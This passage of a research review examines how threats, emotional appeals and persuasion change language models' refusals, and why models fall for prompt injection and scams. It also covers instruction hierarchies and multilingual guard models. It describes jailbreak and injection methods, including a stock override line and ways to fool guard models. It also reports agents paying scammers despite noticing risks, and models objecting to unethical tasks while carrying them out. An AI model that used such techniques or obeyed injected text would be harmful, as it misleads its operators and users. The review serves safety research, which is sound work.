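| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique increased compliance in four Anthropic models, reduced it in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference in the other two. These differences did not follow model size or age. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 complied about equally often when asked directly, but a prior refusal almost eliminated compliance in Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than doubled it in Claude Opus 5.

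The middle column also gives a reason to compare every persuasive prompt with a direct request. Asking one harmless question on the same topic first lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points on average. If Jordan had used the conversations with a harmless opening as the control, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

These questions are very different from requests for a weapon or a drug recipe, so the results are weak evidence about serious jailbreaks. Jordan also tried the technique on 399 refusals that six of the models had produced on standard test sets. None of the six complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less. A retreat apparently helps only on some models, and only when the smaller request asks for an opinion or explanation.

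### Threats and tips on exam questions

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt was plain. The others included offers of money and threats to use violence, complain to the personnel department or shut the model down.

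Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect. A few differences were larger than chance would explain, but they didn't form a useful pattern. The shutdown threat, written as an email between two people, made both Gemini models less accurate because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. A story about a sick mother and a huge payment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by almost 10 points, but had no comparable effect on the other models.

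Accuracy on single questions changed much more, by up to 36 percentage points in one direction and 35 in the other. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt's effect on a particular question is hard to predict. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 tries will differ by at least 36 points in roughly one or two comparisons out of 100, and the science questions alone involved almost 8,000 comparisons.

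These results don't show whether threats weaken refusals. The models had no reason to refuse an engineering question, so the experiment could only show whether a threat made their answers better or worse. A threat might change whether a model answers without changing what it knows.

Samancioglu's study reports "systematic vulnerabilities" to threats in Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but it did not test whether the models gave harmful help. It measured features of the writing, including length, formality and expressions of certainty, in 3,390 responses across ten fields, such as policy analysis, translation and programming. Its most striking figure, a 1,336% increase, refers to formal language. Percentage increases can be very large when the starting amount is small, and some conditions had as few as five responses.

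The labels also make the results hard to interpret. Samancioglu treats more defensive language as a vulnerability, but also lists a 57.6% drop in defensive language as a vulnerability, and counts longer answers as improvements. Samancioglu calls the results correlational and says that they may come from longer or more complicated prompts instead of the threat itself. The study is therefore good evidence that extra text changes a model's style, but it provides almost no evidence about jailbreaks.

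### A threat with and without an order to answer

Someone who warns a model that it will be shut down usually adds that it must answer, and this demand, rather than the threat, might change the model's response. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, separated the effects of the two on 11 models.

The 291 tasks tested whether a model recognized the limits of what it could answer. Depending on the task, the correct response was to say that a question had no answer, ask for clarification, or find an error in a proposed solution. Kumar added a threat to the model's survival, an order that discouraged the correct response, or both. For the unanswerable questions, the order told the model to choose an answer every time and never refuse. Another condition combined the order with a harmless message of about the same length as the threat.

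The threat alone made almost no difference. In all 11 models, accuracy stayed within about three points of a control without a threat. The order, by contrast, lowered accuracy in eight models whether or not a threat came with it:

| Model | Drop with threat and order | Drop with harmless message and order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
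| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.0 | 3.4 |

Kumar's conclusion that the order causes the failures is well supported, but the claim that the threat does not is too simple, because the threat made a large difference to some models once the order was present. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points with the harmless message and 30 with the threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less with the threat than without it, and Kumar suggests the threat may have made the prompt look suspicious. The results with and without the threat come from separate runs, but the models' baseline scores hardly changed between them.

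The test of the threat alone also has a flaw. For seven of the models, it included a prompt to reason before answering, while the test with both threat and order did not. Reasoning might have helped those models stay accurate despite the threat. For the other four, the reasoning prompt was absent or had no visible effect, and removing the order still restored their accuracy, so the main result doesn't depend on this flaw.

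The harder objection is that a wrong guess may not count as a failure here. On the unanswerable questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.7% under the threat and order, but the prompt included explicit instructions to choose a letter and not to claim that information was missing. A student with the same instructions would guess too. Kumar points out that businesses often give similar orders to customer-service bots, where a confident guess can do real damage. Still, obeying an order to guess is quite different from helping with a crime, and none of the 291 tasks was a harmful request.

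Anthropic's models were also less immune than Kumar's summary suggests. On the tasks that called for clarification, Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 points and Haiku 4.5 lost 14. These tasks made up about a ninth of the total, so the losses barely affected the average.

### Threats in a hospital

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a threat produces harmful behaviour. The researchers gave 20 models short hospital cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as skipping consent or ignoring an allergy alert. The model chose among four actions, two of them unsafe. Some cases were invented, and others combined one of 100 real hospital discharge recommendations with a request that contradicted it.

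Each case appeared without pressure and with six kinds of pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. The threat was a warning that refusing would count against the staff member in an evaluation. The models gave about 10 million answers. When the prompt contained no safety advice, they chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time without pressure and 16.0% of the time when a superior gave the order. The rate was 15.3% when the model was assured that someone else would take responsibility. The threat produced a lower rate than that, so it added at most about one percentage point.

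Omar and colleagues also ran the cases with a short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe. Unsafe choices fell to between 8.3% and 9.6%, depending on the kind of pressure. The reminder had several times as much effect as any of the pressures.

The exact figures call for some caution, because the paper's overall rate of 16.6% without the reminder is higher than the rate for any single condition, so the averages can't all have been computed in the same way. The format also matters, since a model that picks from four listed actions doesn't have to write anything dangerous and can't refuse in its own words. The threat was also mild compared with a warning that someone will die.

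### Emotional appeals

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before ordinary test questions. Across six benchmarks and three open models, accuracy usually changed very little. Stronger wording changed it only slightly more, and sentences written by people produced the same overall pattern as those written by a model. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where a user's feelings could plausibly matter to the answer. Like the Wharton report on threats, the study did not examine refusals.

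*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) does use harmful requests. It adds one of four short messages to each request, expressing praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. But every message also tells the model to answer directly. Given Kumar's results, this is an obvious problem, because a rise in compliance could come from that instruction rather than the emotion. A control with only the instruction would separate the two effects.

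### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures how much a threat alone weakens a current model's refusal of a seriously harmful request. Meincke and colleagues used requests that models should refuse, but tested no threats apart from a time limit. Kumar separated the threat from the order, but used harmless tasks. Omar and colleagues combined threats with unsafe choices, but in a multiple-choice test.

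A simple experiment could present each of a set of harmful requests plainly, with a threat, with an order to answer, and with both. It would also need a neutral message as long as the threat. Threats against the model are worth testing separately from threats against other people, since a claim that someone will be hurt gives the model a possible reason to help. Users' threats to harm themselves are also worth testing separately, since a flat refusal may not be the safest response.

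*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) combines five languages with five kinds of pressure (authority, urgency, what colleagues do, a claim of prior approval, and earlier cooperation). It does not include threats. The researchers gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex, along with tools for carrying them out. They tested every combination with two versions of the system prompt, for a total of 194,400 trials.

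The models took harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt instructed them to refuse unethical requests, and in 13.64% when it didn't. The baseline in a test of persuasion can therefore vary widely depending on what the operator has written. Bonás and colleagues also found that models sometimes objected to a request while carrying it out. The judge model identified this in 8.57% of cases where a model made a substantive tool call, although a human checker confirmed only two-thirds of such labels in a small sample. An experiment that graded only the written replies could count these cases as successful refusals.

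### Why framing might work

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they suggest two causes. Models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Developers then train models on human feedback, and people tend to reward polite, cooperative answers. They call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", a term that means it resembles human behaviour but doesn't imply that models have human feelings.

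Some evidence fits the idea that the patterns come from human text. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan, without giving figures, that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favours it, while a survey of AI systems has no effect. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that in conversations between two models, a model in the lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests, as people in that position tend to. Some of those requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

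Jordan's results are harder to explain this way. Large models from different companies probably learn from much the same kinds of human text, yet the same technique helped with some and backfired with others. Its effect on Claude Opus 5 was also far larger than reviews find in people. If models learn the pattern from human text, later training must strongly affect whether they show it. None of the persuasion studies above tested this directly by comparing the same model before and after that training, as Shen and colleagues did for languages.

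The idea that training for agreeableness is to blame has had little testing either. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* takes a suitable approach by giving different versions of a model the same harmful requests, with and without emotional pressure. But every emotional message also includes an order to answer, so it is difficult to tell which kind of pressure the model resisted.

Susceptibility to pressure also seems to depend on the kind of pressure, even within one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its overall accuracy under Kumar's threats and orders, and complied less when a request followed a larger one it had refused. But its compliance rose from 6% to 66% when a relative asked instead of a stranger.

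Another explanation is that models partly treat a framing as evidence about who is asking. A question is more likely to be innocent if students commonly discuss it, for example. If models reason this way, they may be drawing sensible conclusions from claims they can't check, and the attack is closer to deception than to persuasion. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Praise and reciprocity, which reveal little about the user's purpose, had the smallest effects in the 2026 study, and social proof had a larger one. But authority, which should be informative, added just 10 points. Researchers could test the explanation by having a user cite an expert's approval that clearly has no bearing on whether the request is safe.

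Reasoning before answering did not remove the effect. Some models identified the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, in patterns learned during training. Their main study can't confirm this, because all three models had reasoning switched on. Running the same prompts with it switched off would show whether reasoning protects a model, makes no difference, or helps it justify complying.

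## Why models lack dependable common sense about threats

People can often spot a trick without knowing anything about its subject. A shop worker doesn't need fraud training to find it odd that a customer wants the contents of the till. Common-sense threat detection means noticing that a request doesn't fit the speaker, the role or the situation, and then stopping to check, though a person or a model can notice the mismatch and still carry on without checking.

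Recognizing a dangerous topic is a different ability from recognizing a threat. Safety training covers topics like weapons and fraud, but money in a till isn't a dangerous topic, so this training does little to teach a model to keep the till shut. A question about a dangerous topic can also be entirely appropriate, as when a pharmacist asks about a fatal dose.

Models respond to harmful requests much more safely when the harm is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests that appeared word for word with the same requests broken into fragments, which the model had to piece together. Models handled the explicit requests safely 100% of the time with no other text around them, and 95% of the time in the longest contexts. They responded safely far less often when they had to infer the goal, even with no distracting text.

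### The drive-through argument

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that people have this kind of common sense and models don't. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Barath Raghavan published the essay in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Schneier posted it on his blog on 22 January 2026. In their example, a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to disregard earlier instructions and hand over the cash. No worker would do it, they write, but models fall for this sort of thing. Their argument has four premises:

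1. People weigh several kinds of context at once: what they see and hear (perceptual), who is asking (relational), and what is proper in their role (normative). Instinct, experience of other people and workplace training all help.
2. Models receive everything as tokens, and flatten these kinds of context into similarity between texts.
3. Developers train models to give an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and to please the user. Training also concentrates on the average case, while attackers look for the rare one.
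4. People pause when something feels wrong. An unsure worker asks the boss, but a model just decides.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". Companies can block particular attacks once they know about them, but a general safeguard is impossible with today's models. Agents make the problem worse because they act on their mistakes. The essay ends by arguing that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A drive-through needs speed and security, so its agent should handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

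The essay concludes that models are more gullible than people and that no general safeguard is possible, but it contains no measurements. Showing the first claim would require trying the same tricks on both models and people. The second depends on how models work, and could be true even of a model that was harder to fool than most people.

### The same tricks on people and models

Schneier and Raghavan give a good counterexample to their own first premise, which relies on the common sense of fast-food workers. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

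The telephone probably mattered, because a manager on the phone can't see a uniform or a face and has only the caller's words to go on. A chatbot is always in that position. Some of the difference between the worker at the window and the model may therefore come from what each can observe rather than how well each judges it.

People also struggle to recognize threats in text conversations. In a romance-scam experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human partner and with a model posing as a human. They trusted the model more, and significantly more of them complied with its request (46%) than with the human's. Some briefly doubted that the model was a person, but readily accepted an excuse about being forgetful and continued the conversation.

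The closest direct comparisons between people and models involve dark patterns, which are web designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a paid extra that is already ticked. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gave 200 people the same tasks as web agents. The dark patterns worked on people in 31% of tasks on artificial sites and 33% on real ones, compared with over 70% for agents on both. *SusBench* (2025), however, found no clear overall difference between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and its best agent avoided 68.3%.

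The human results are almost identical, since avoiding 67.5% means falling for 32.5%. The agent results differ, and the studies used different sites and tricks. DECEPTICON also found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more, so greater ability alone may not fix the problem.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people fall for deceptive designs out of habit, while agents fall for similar ones because they concentrate on finishing the task. When agents avoided a trick, it was often by accident, because the shortest route to the goal bypassed it.

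Dark patterns are milder than fraud, and these results can't show who is more gullible in general. They do suggest that calling every current model "far more gullible" is an overstatement.

### One channel for instructions and data

The second premise has better support. David C, who made the earlier comparison with SQL injection, calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. For example, an assistant might delete its owner's files because a stranger told it to in an email. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a model because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training it to prefer some instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds that distinction on top. He advises reducing the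 likelihood of such attacks and the damage they can do, and not using a model where the remaining risk is too great.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained a probe to read the role of a text, such as a user's message or the model's own reasoning, from the model's activations. The training data placed identical web text inside different role markers, so the probe couldn't rely on content or style. But when a text's style conflicted with its marker, the probe's readings followed the style. Text written like the model's own reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning, even when it came from someone else.

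Models do form an internal estimate of who is speaking, so context is not completely flattened. But that estimate depends heavily on how the text sounds, which an attacker controls.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to overcome this by training models to rank instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, which puts the system message first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's message and the output of tools, such as a fetched web page.

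The rule works through these sources in order. Let B be the set of answers that the sources so far allow, and C the set that the next source allows:

- If some answers are in both sets, keep only those (B ∩ C).
- If there are none, keep B and ignore the new instructions.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for a reply in French. The allowed answers are then those in French that don't reveal the PIN. If a web page tells the model to reveal the PIN, no allowed answer can follow that instruction, so the model should ignore it.

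Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to make GPT-5 mini break a higher-ranked rule, and revised the messages when they failed. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential, to discourage blanket refusal.

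| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the higher rule, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Kept the higher rule, human attackers who adapted | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Kept the system message over the user's | 84% | 95% |
| Kept the system message over the developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Handled harmless look-alikes correctly | 79% | 100% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's older o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

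With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but they are good evidence that models can improve greatly despite the one-channel problem. Human attackers still succeeded about 12% of the time, so the improvements fall well short of a guarantee.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking of instructions brittle in recent tests of commercial models. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways it can fail. The model can miss an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reason correctly but still give an answer that breaks the rule.

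Ranking instructions by source is also narrower than common sense. It helps against impostors, because a user who claims to be a police officer still ranks as a user. A perfectly trained model would have resisted the telephone hoax for that reason alone. But the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't help when a request is strange and nobody thought to write a rule against it.

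Schneier and Raghavan are more cautious about the causes than their conclusion suggests. They say scientists don't know how much of the weakness is inherent in models and how much comes from training. They blame training choices for overconfidence and eagerness to please, and poor engineering for the missing reflex. They think only resistance to prompt injection needs a fundamental scientific advance, and they don't know whether a model with a single channel can ever be immune. So their claim that general safeguards are impossible is best read as a claim about complete protection, which people don't have either.

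### Recognizing harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues found that models can register harm in low-resource languages without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more generally for this split between registering harm and refusing, inside three small open models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

They measured the activations at two points in each prompt. One was the last token of the user's request, and the other was the last of the markers that the chat software adds after it. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They could then score any other request:

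s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the list of activations for the request, and the two μ's are the averages. cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful requests that were refused.

Cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one help separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered still scored like harmful ones on average, and the harmless requests it refused scored like harmless ones. After the closing markers, this reversed, and the score matched whether the model was about to answer or refuse. Removing those markers also cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%, with smaller drops in the other two models. Refusal therefore seems to form partly after the request ends.

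Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations to test cause and effect. They took a refusal direction from the activations after the markers, much as Arditi and colleagues had, and a harmfulness direction in the same way from those at the end of the request. Adding either direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

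For harmless requests, the correct reply was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change it to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. If both directions represented harm, both should have changed the reply.

A model can therefore recognize that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. Some of the jailbreaks tested suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes moved the harm signal itself to the harmless side, and in those cases the model seems to have misjudged the request.

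The score also gives a rough idea of how often models recognize harm in the requests they wrongly answer. Among the harmful requests each model accepted, 94% scored as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. For the two newer models, the score showed no sign of recognition in over 40% of these failures. The percentages are approximate because Zhao and colleagues set the dividing line at zero and say the best line may lie elsewhere. Still, the model recognized the harm and answered anyway in only some of the failures.

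Newer commercial models also show some evidence of this split. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested nine models on spoken requests and scored whether each one identified the intended action and the resulting harm. Gemini 3 Flash identified both in 70.7% of the requests but answered half of all requests, so it must have answered at least a fifth of them despite identifying the harm. The models were worst at recognizing harm to the user, which they most often labeled as no harm.

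All of these experiments concern harmful requests. A signal that separates requests about bomb-making from requests about cooking may not help detect a legal payment that makes no sense.

### Noticing a scam and paying anyway

Fraudulent websites are a better test of common sense, because tasks like renting a flat or buying a television are harmless in themselves. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites in 26 languages from reported frauds, along with 53 legitimate sites. They gave web agents ordinary tasks on these sites. Every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, such as making a payment or entering a password. An agent that took that step counted as deceived.

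The share of scam sites that deceived the agents ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across six models, the agents stopped and warned the user in 75% of attempts, and almost half of those warnings came before the decisive evidence appeared on the screen. The agents also completed nearly all the tasks on legitimate sites. The fourth premise is wrong if it means that models never pause.

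But the pause isn't dependable. When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The question invites suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the models had recognized the same scams while working. The task records are better evidence, because in 45% of the deceived runs the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that it would have to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100, then paid. Another questioned sending a private individual a $150 deposit that wouldn't count towards the rent, then sent it.

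About nine in ten of the deceived agents that expressed a concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. These explanations fit the premise that models are trained to please, though a model's stated reason may not be why it continued. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

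Agents were far more careful with passwords than with money. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved payments and 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, they made the payment 23% of the time, but gave up sensitive details in only 3 of 360 cases. One possible reason is that models have learned to recognize well-known danger signs, such as a request for a password, better than they have learned to notice things that are suspicious only in context, such as an odd fee. Another is that the user had often asked the agent to buy something, so some payment was expected.

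A one-sentence reminder that some sites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, and reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by only 3 points. Telling the models that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that a model can't tell whether it is deployed or working through a hypothetical case. If that were the main problem, the statement about real payments should have helped more, unless the models disregarded it.

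Only 13 of the 492 deceived runs included a visit to the site's terms, reviews, contact or "About" page after the warning sign appeared. When Wu and colleagues allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. Many people wouldn't have checked either, and the study has no human comparison. The researchers added the warning sign to about half of the sites, which made those scams easier to spot than real ones often are.

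### Models as phishing and scam detectors

Models do better when their only task is to detect threats. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) gave models the address, code and screenshot of websites and asked whether each was a phishing site, one that imitates a trusted site to steal information. A GPT model caught 93.9% of the phishing sites and Google's Gemini caught 90.5%. They wrongly flagged 2.9% and 6.2% of harmless sites, respectively. GPT also answered "uncertain" for 22.2% of harmless sites. A model that admits doubt can refer the decision to a person, but a person who had to inspect more than a fifth of all harmless sites would soon stop looking carefully.

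Large language models also handle unfamiliar scams better than older classifiers do. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) compared them with BERT, an earlier and smaller language model that the researchers had trained on known scams. BERT struggled with new examples, while the large models generalized better across datasets. Still, the paper concludes that they are no "silver-bullet solution".

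False alarms are a bigger problem in other languages. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports these false positive rates:

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 caught slightly more phishing in Bangla than in English, but it also flagged nearly a third of the harmless Bangla emails. A Bangla speaker is therefore more likely to have an honest message flagged as phishing. In the jailbreak tests, by contrast, the usual failure outside English was too little caution.

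The phishing detection rates are much less certain. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 170 harmless emails and nine phishing ones, so one phishing email would change the detection rate by 11 percentage points. Because phishing was rare in the set, only 32% of the English emails GPT-4o flagged were phishing. The same study found that prompt injection could fool the detectors, which have to read the attacker's text to judge it.

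Specialized training can reduce false alarms. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested models on telephone scams and found an average false positive rate of 24% for commercial models, but 2% for small models trained on the task. The researchers also had people judge calls that might be fraudulent. Warnings from the trained model at each stage of a call raised their suspicion more than a single fixed alert did. This experiment tested whether a model can help people, not whether it spots scams better than they do.

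### Cups of water, an emergency and a security tester

Schneier and Raghavan retell a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. They write that a human worker would just have laughed. But according to IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's*, a video of the order shows the system connecting the customer to an employee almost at once. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) reports that he placed the order to force a person to take over.

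Water isn't a dangerous topic, and the order is suspicious only because no customer needs that much of it. The system stopped and called a person, as Schneier and Raghavan recommend for a drive-through, but it may not have noticed anything odd. A simple limit on quantities would have had the same effect, and it would miss a strange request for a single burger.

The customer also got what he wanted. Anyone who knows the rule for calling an employee can use it to take up that employee's time. This matters in a system that had handled some 2 million orders, according to United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. Passing problems to a person also gives up some of the speed that a less capable agent is supposed to provide under the trilemma. OpenAI's training made GPT-5 mini much harder to attack with little loss of ability, so the conflict between smart and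 secure isn't strict either. The trilemma is a useful rule of thumb for designers, but the essay doesn't show that a system can't be fast, smart and secure at once.

A message about a real emergency can look just like a manipulative one. Suppose a parent writes that their child has swallowed some tablets and demands to know immediately how many would be dangerous. The message is urgent and distressed, and it asks about a harmful dose. A model that has learned to treat those cues as signs of manipulation may delay urgent help. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and the false alarms in phishing tests are only indirect evidence.

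Mistaking real emergencies for tricks could be common. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such messages are tricks. A model that flags 90% of the tricks and 10% of the genuine messages will flag 90 tricks and 990 real emergencies, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags will be telling the truth. Often the model doesn't need to decide who is honest. It can tell the parent to call emergency services or a poison centre immediately and to keep the packet at hand, which helps a frightened parent but is of very little use to a would-be poisoner.

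Suppose a user says that the company has hired them to test its assistant's security, and asks for customer records to prove that the system leaks. A model might notice that the request is odd, but even perfect judgement of the text wouldn't settle whether the claim is true, as with someone who claims to be a pharmacist. A receptionist would ring the security office. The workplace mostly makes this check possible, by providing a number to call and a rule about when to call it, and a chatbot has an equivalent only if the operator builds it in.

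Without such a check, the assistant can sensibly rank the claim by its source. The claim arrived in a user's message, so it has only a user's authority, and the assistant should withhold the records. A genuine tester loses little, because the operator can grant access in the system prompt or through a separate account. But the parent in the emergency can't wait for authorization, so a rule that treated every unverified claim this way could be fatal.

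## Detectors and filters across languages

In addition to relying on the model's own refusals, operators can add a detector, a separate check that reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks the text if it looks harmful. Most detectors search for listed words, get a label from a guard model, compare the prompt with known attacks, read the protected model's activations, or translate the text into English before applying another check. All five methods have trouble with some languages, for different reasons.

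### Keyword rules

A keyword rule blocks any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It takes very little compute to run, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it works only in the languages and scripts that the list covers.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a keyword list and four trained models in 11 languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test statements. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted an insult to condemn it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or open insults.

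In English, the keyword list flagged 53% of the harmless statements and missed 61% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged 4% of the harmless statements and missed every hateful one. In Hindi, it flagged nothing, because the list has Hindi words in Devanagari script and the test statements were in Latin letters. Comparing false positives alone would therefore make the list seem to treat Hindi speakers best, even though it missed every hateful statement in Hindi.

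Adding words to the list wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers put very common words back on the English list, the share of hateful statements it missed fell to 46%, but the false positive rate rose to 70%. The correct detections came mostly from names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", which also caused the false positives.

Indirect framing gets past a keyword list in any language. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of an adult stranger who asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about the chats. An older sibling planning a surprise present could write the same sentence, so a keyword list can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

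### Guard models

Developers usually make a guard model by training a small language model on labelled examples. Some guards apply fixed categories of harm, and others apply rules that the operator supplies. The software blocks text when the guard's probability for the label "unsafe" exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Unlike a keyword list, a guard can recognize a harmful request in wording that was not in its training examples.

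But a guard is also a language model, so an attacker can mislead it through the text it judges, for instance by including instructions on which label to give. Such prompt injection has already worked on models that check emails for phishing. A guard that reads only the answers is harder to attack this way, since the attacker must first get the protected model to write the misleading passage. A guard can also misread text that contains no prompt injection. If it is worse at Zulu than the model it protects, it may treat a harmful request as nonsense when the protected model can interpret it.

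*BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual guards, scores them with three common measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The second measure is the false positive rate. The third, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 100%. The score depends on what share of the test texts is harmful, so it is a poor guide to how the guard would perform on ordinary traffic.

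### What a list of languages shows

PolyGuard, an open guard model, covers 17 languages according to its developers, and Alibaba says its Qwen3Guard covers 119. These counts reflect the languages each developer meant to cover, but they don't measure how well the guard works in each.

According to *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million examples, but the work doesn't directly study Bangla mixed with English or written in Latin letters. PolyGuard's test set, PolyGuardPrompts, contains the same 1,709 conversations in all 17 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) says the test set was translated from English safety data. A high score therefore shows mainly that a guard can handle translated English, which may be quite different from what a Hindi speaker would type.

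Even on this test, detection is much worse in some of the covered languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1% for its small multilingual guard, five points above a Qwen3Guard model five times the size. The new guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Its developers ran the test themselves and used failures on the benchmark as seeds for extra training examples, so results on other texts may well be worse.

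Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on their harmless and hateful statements:

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard, hateful missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
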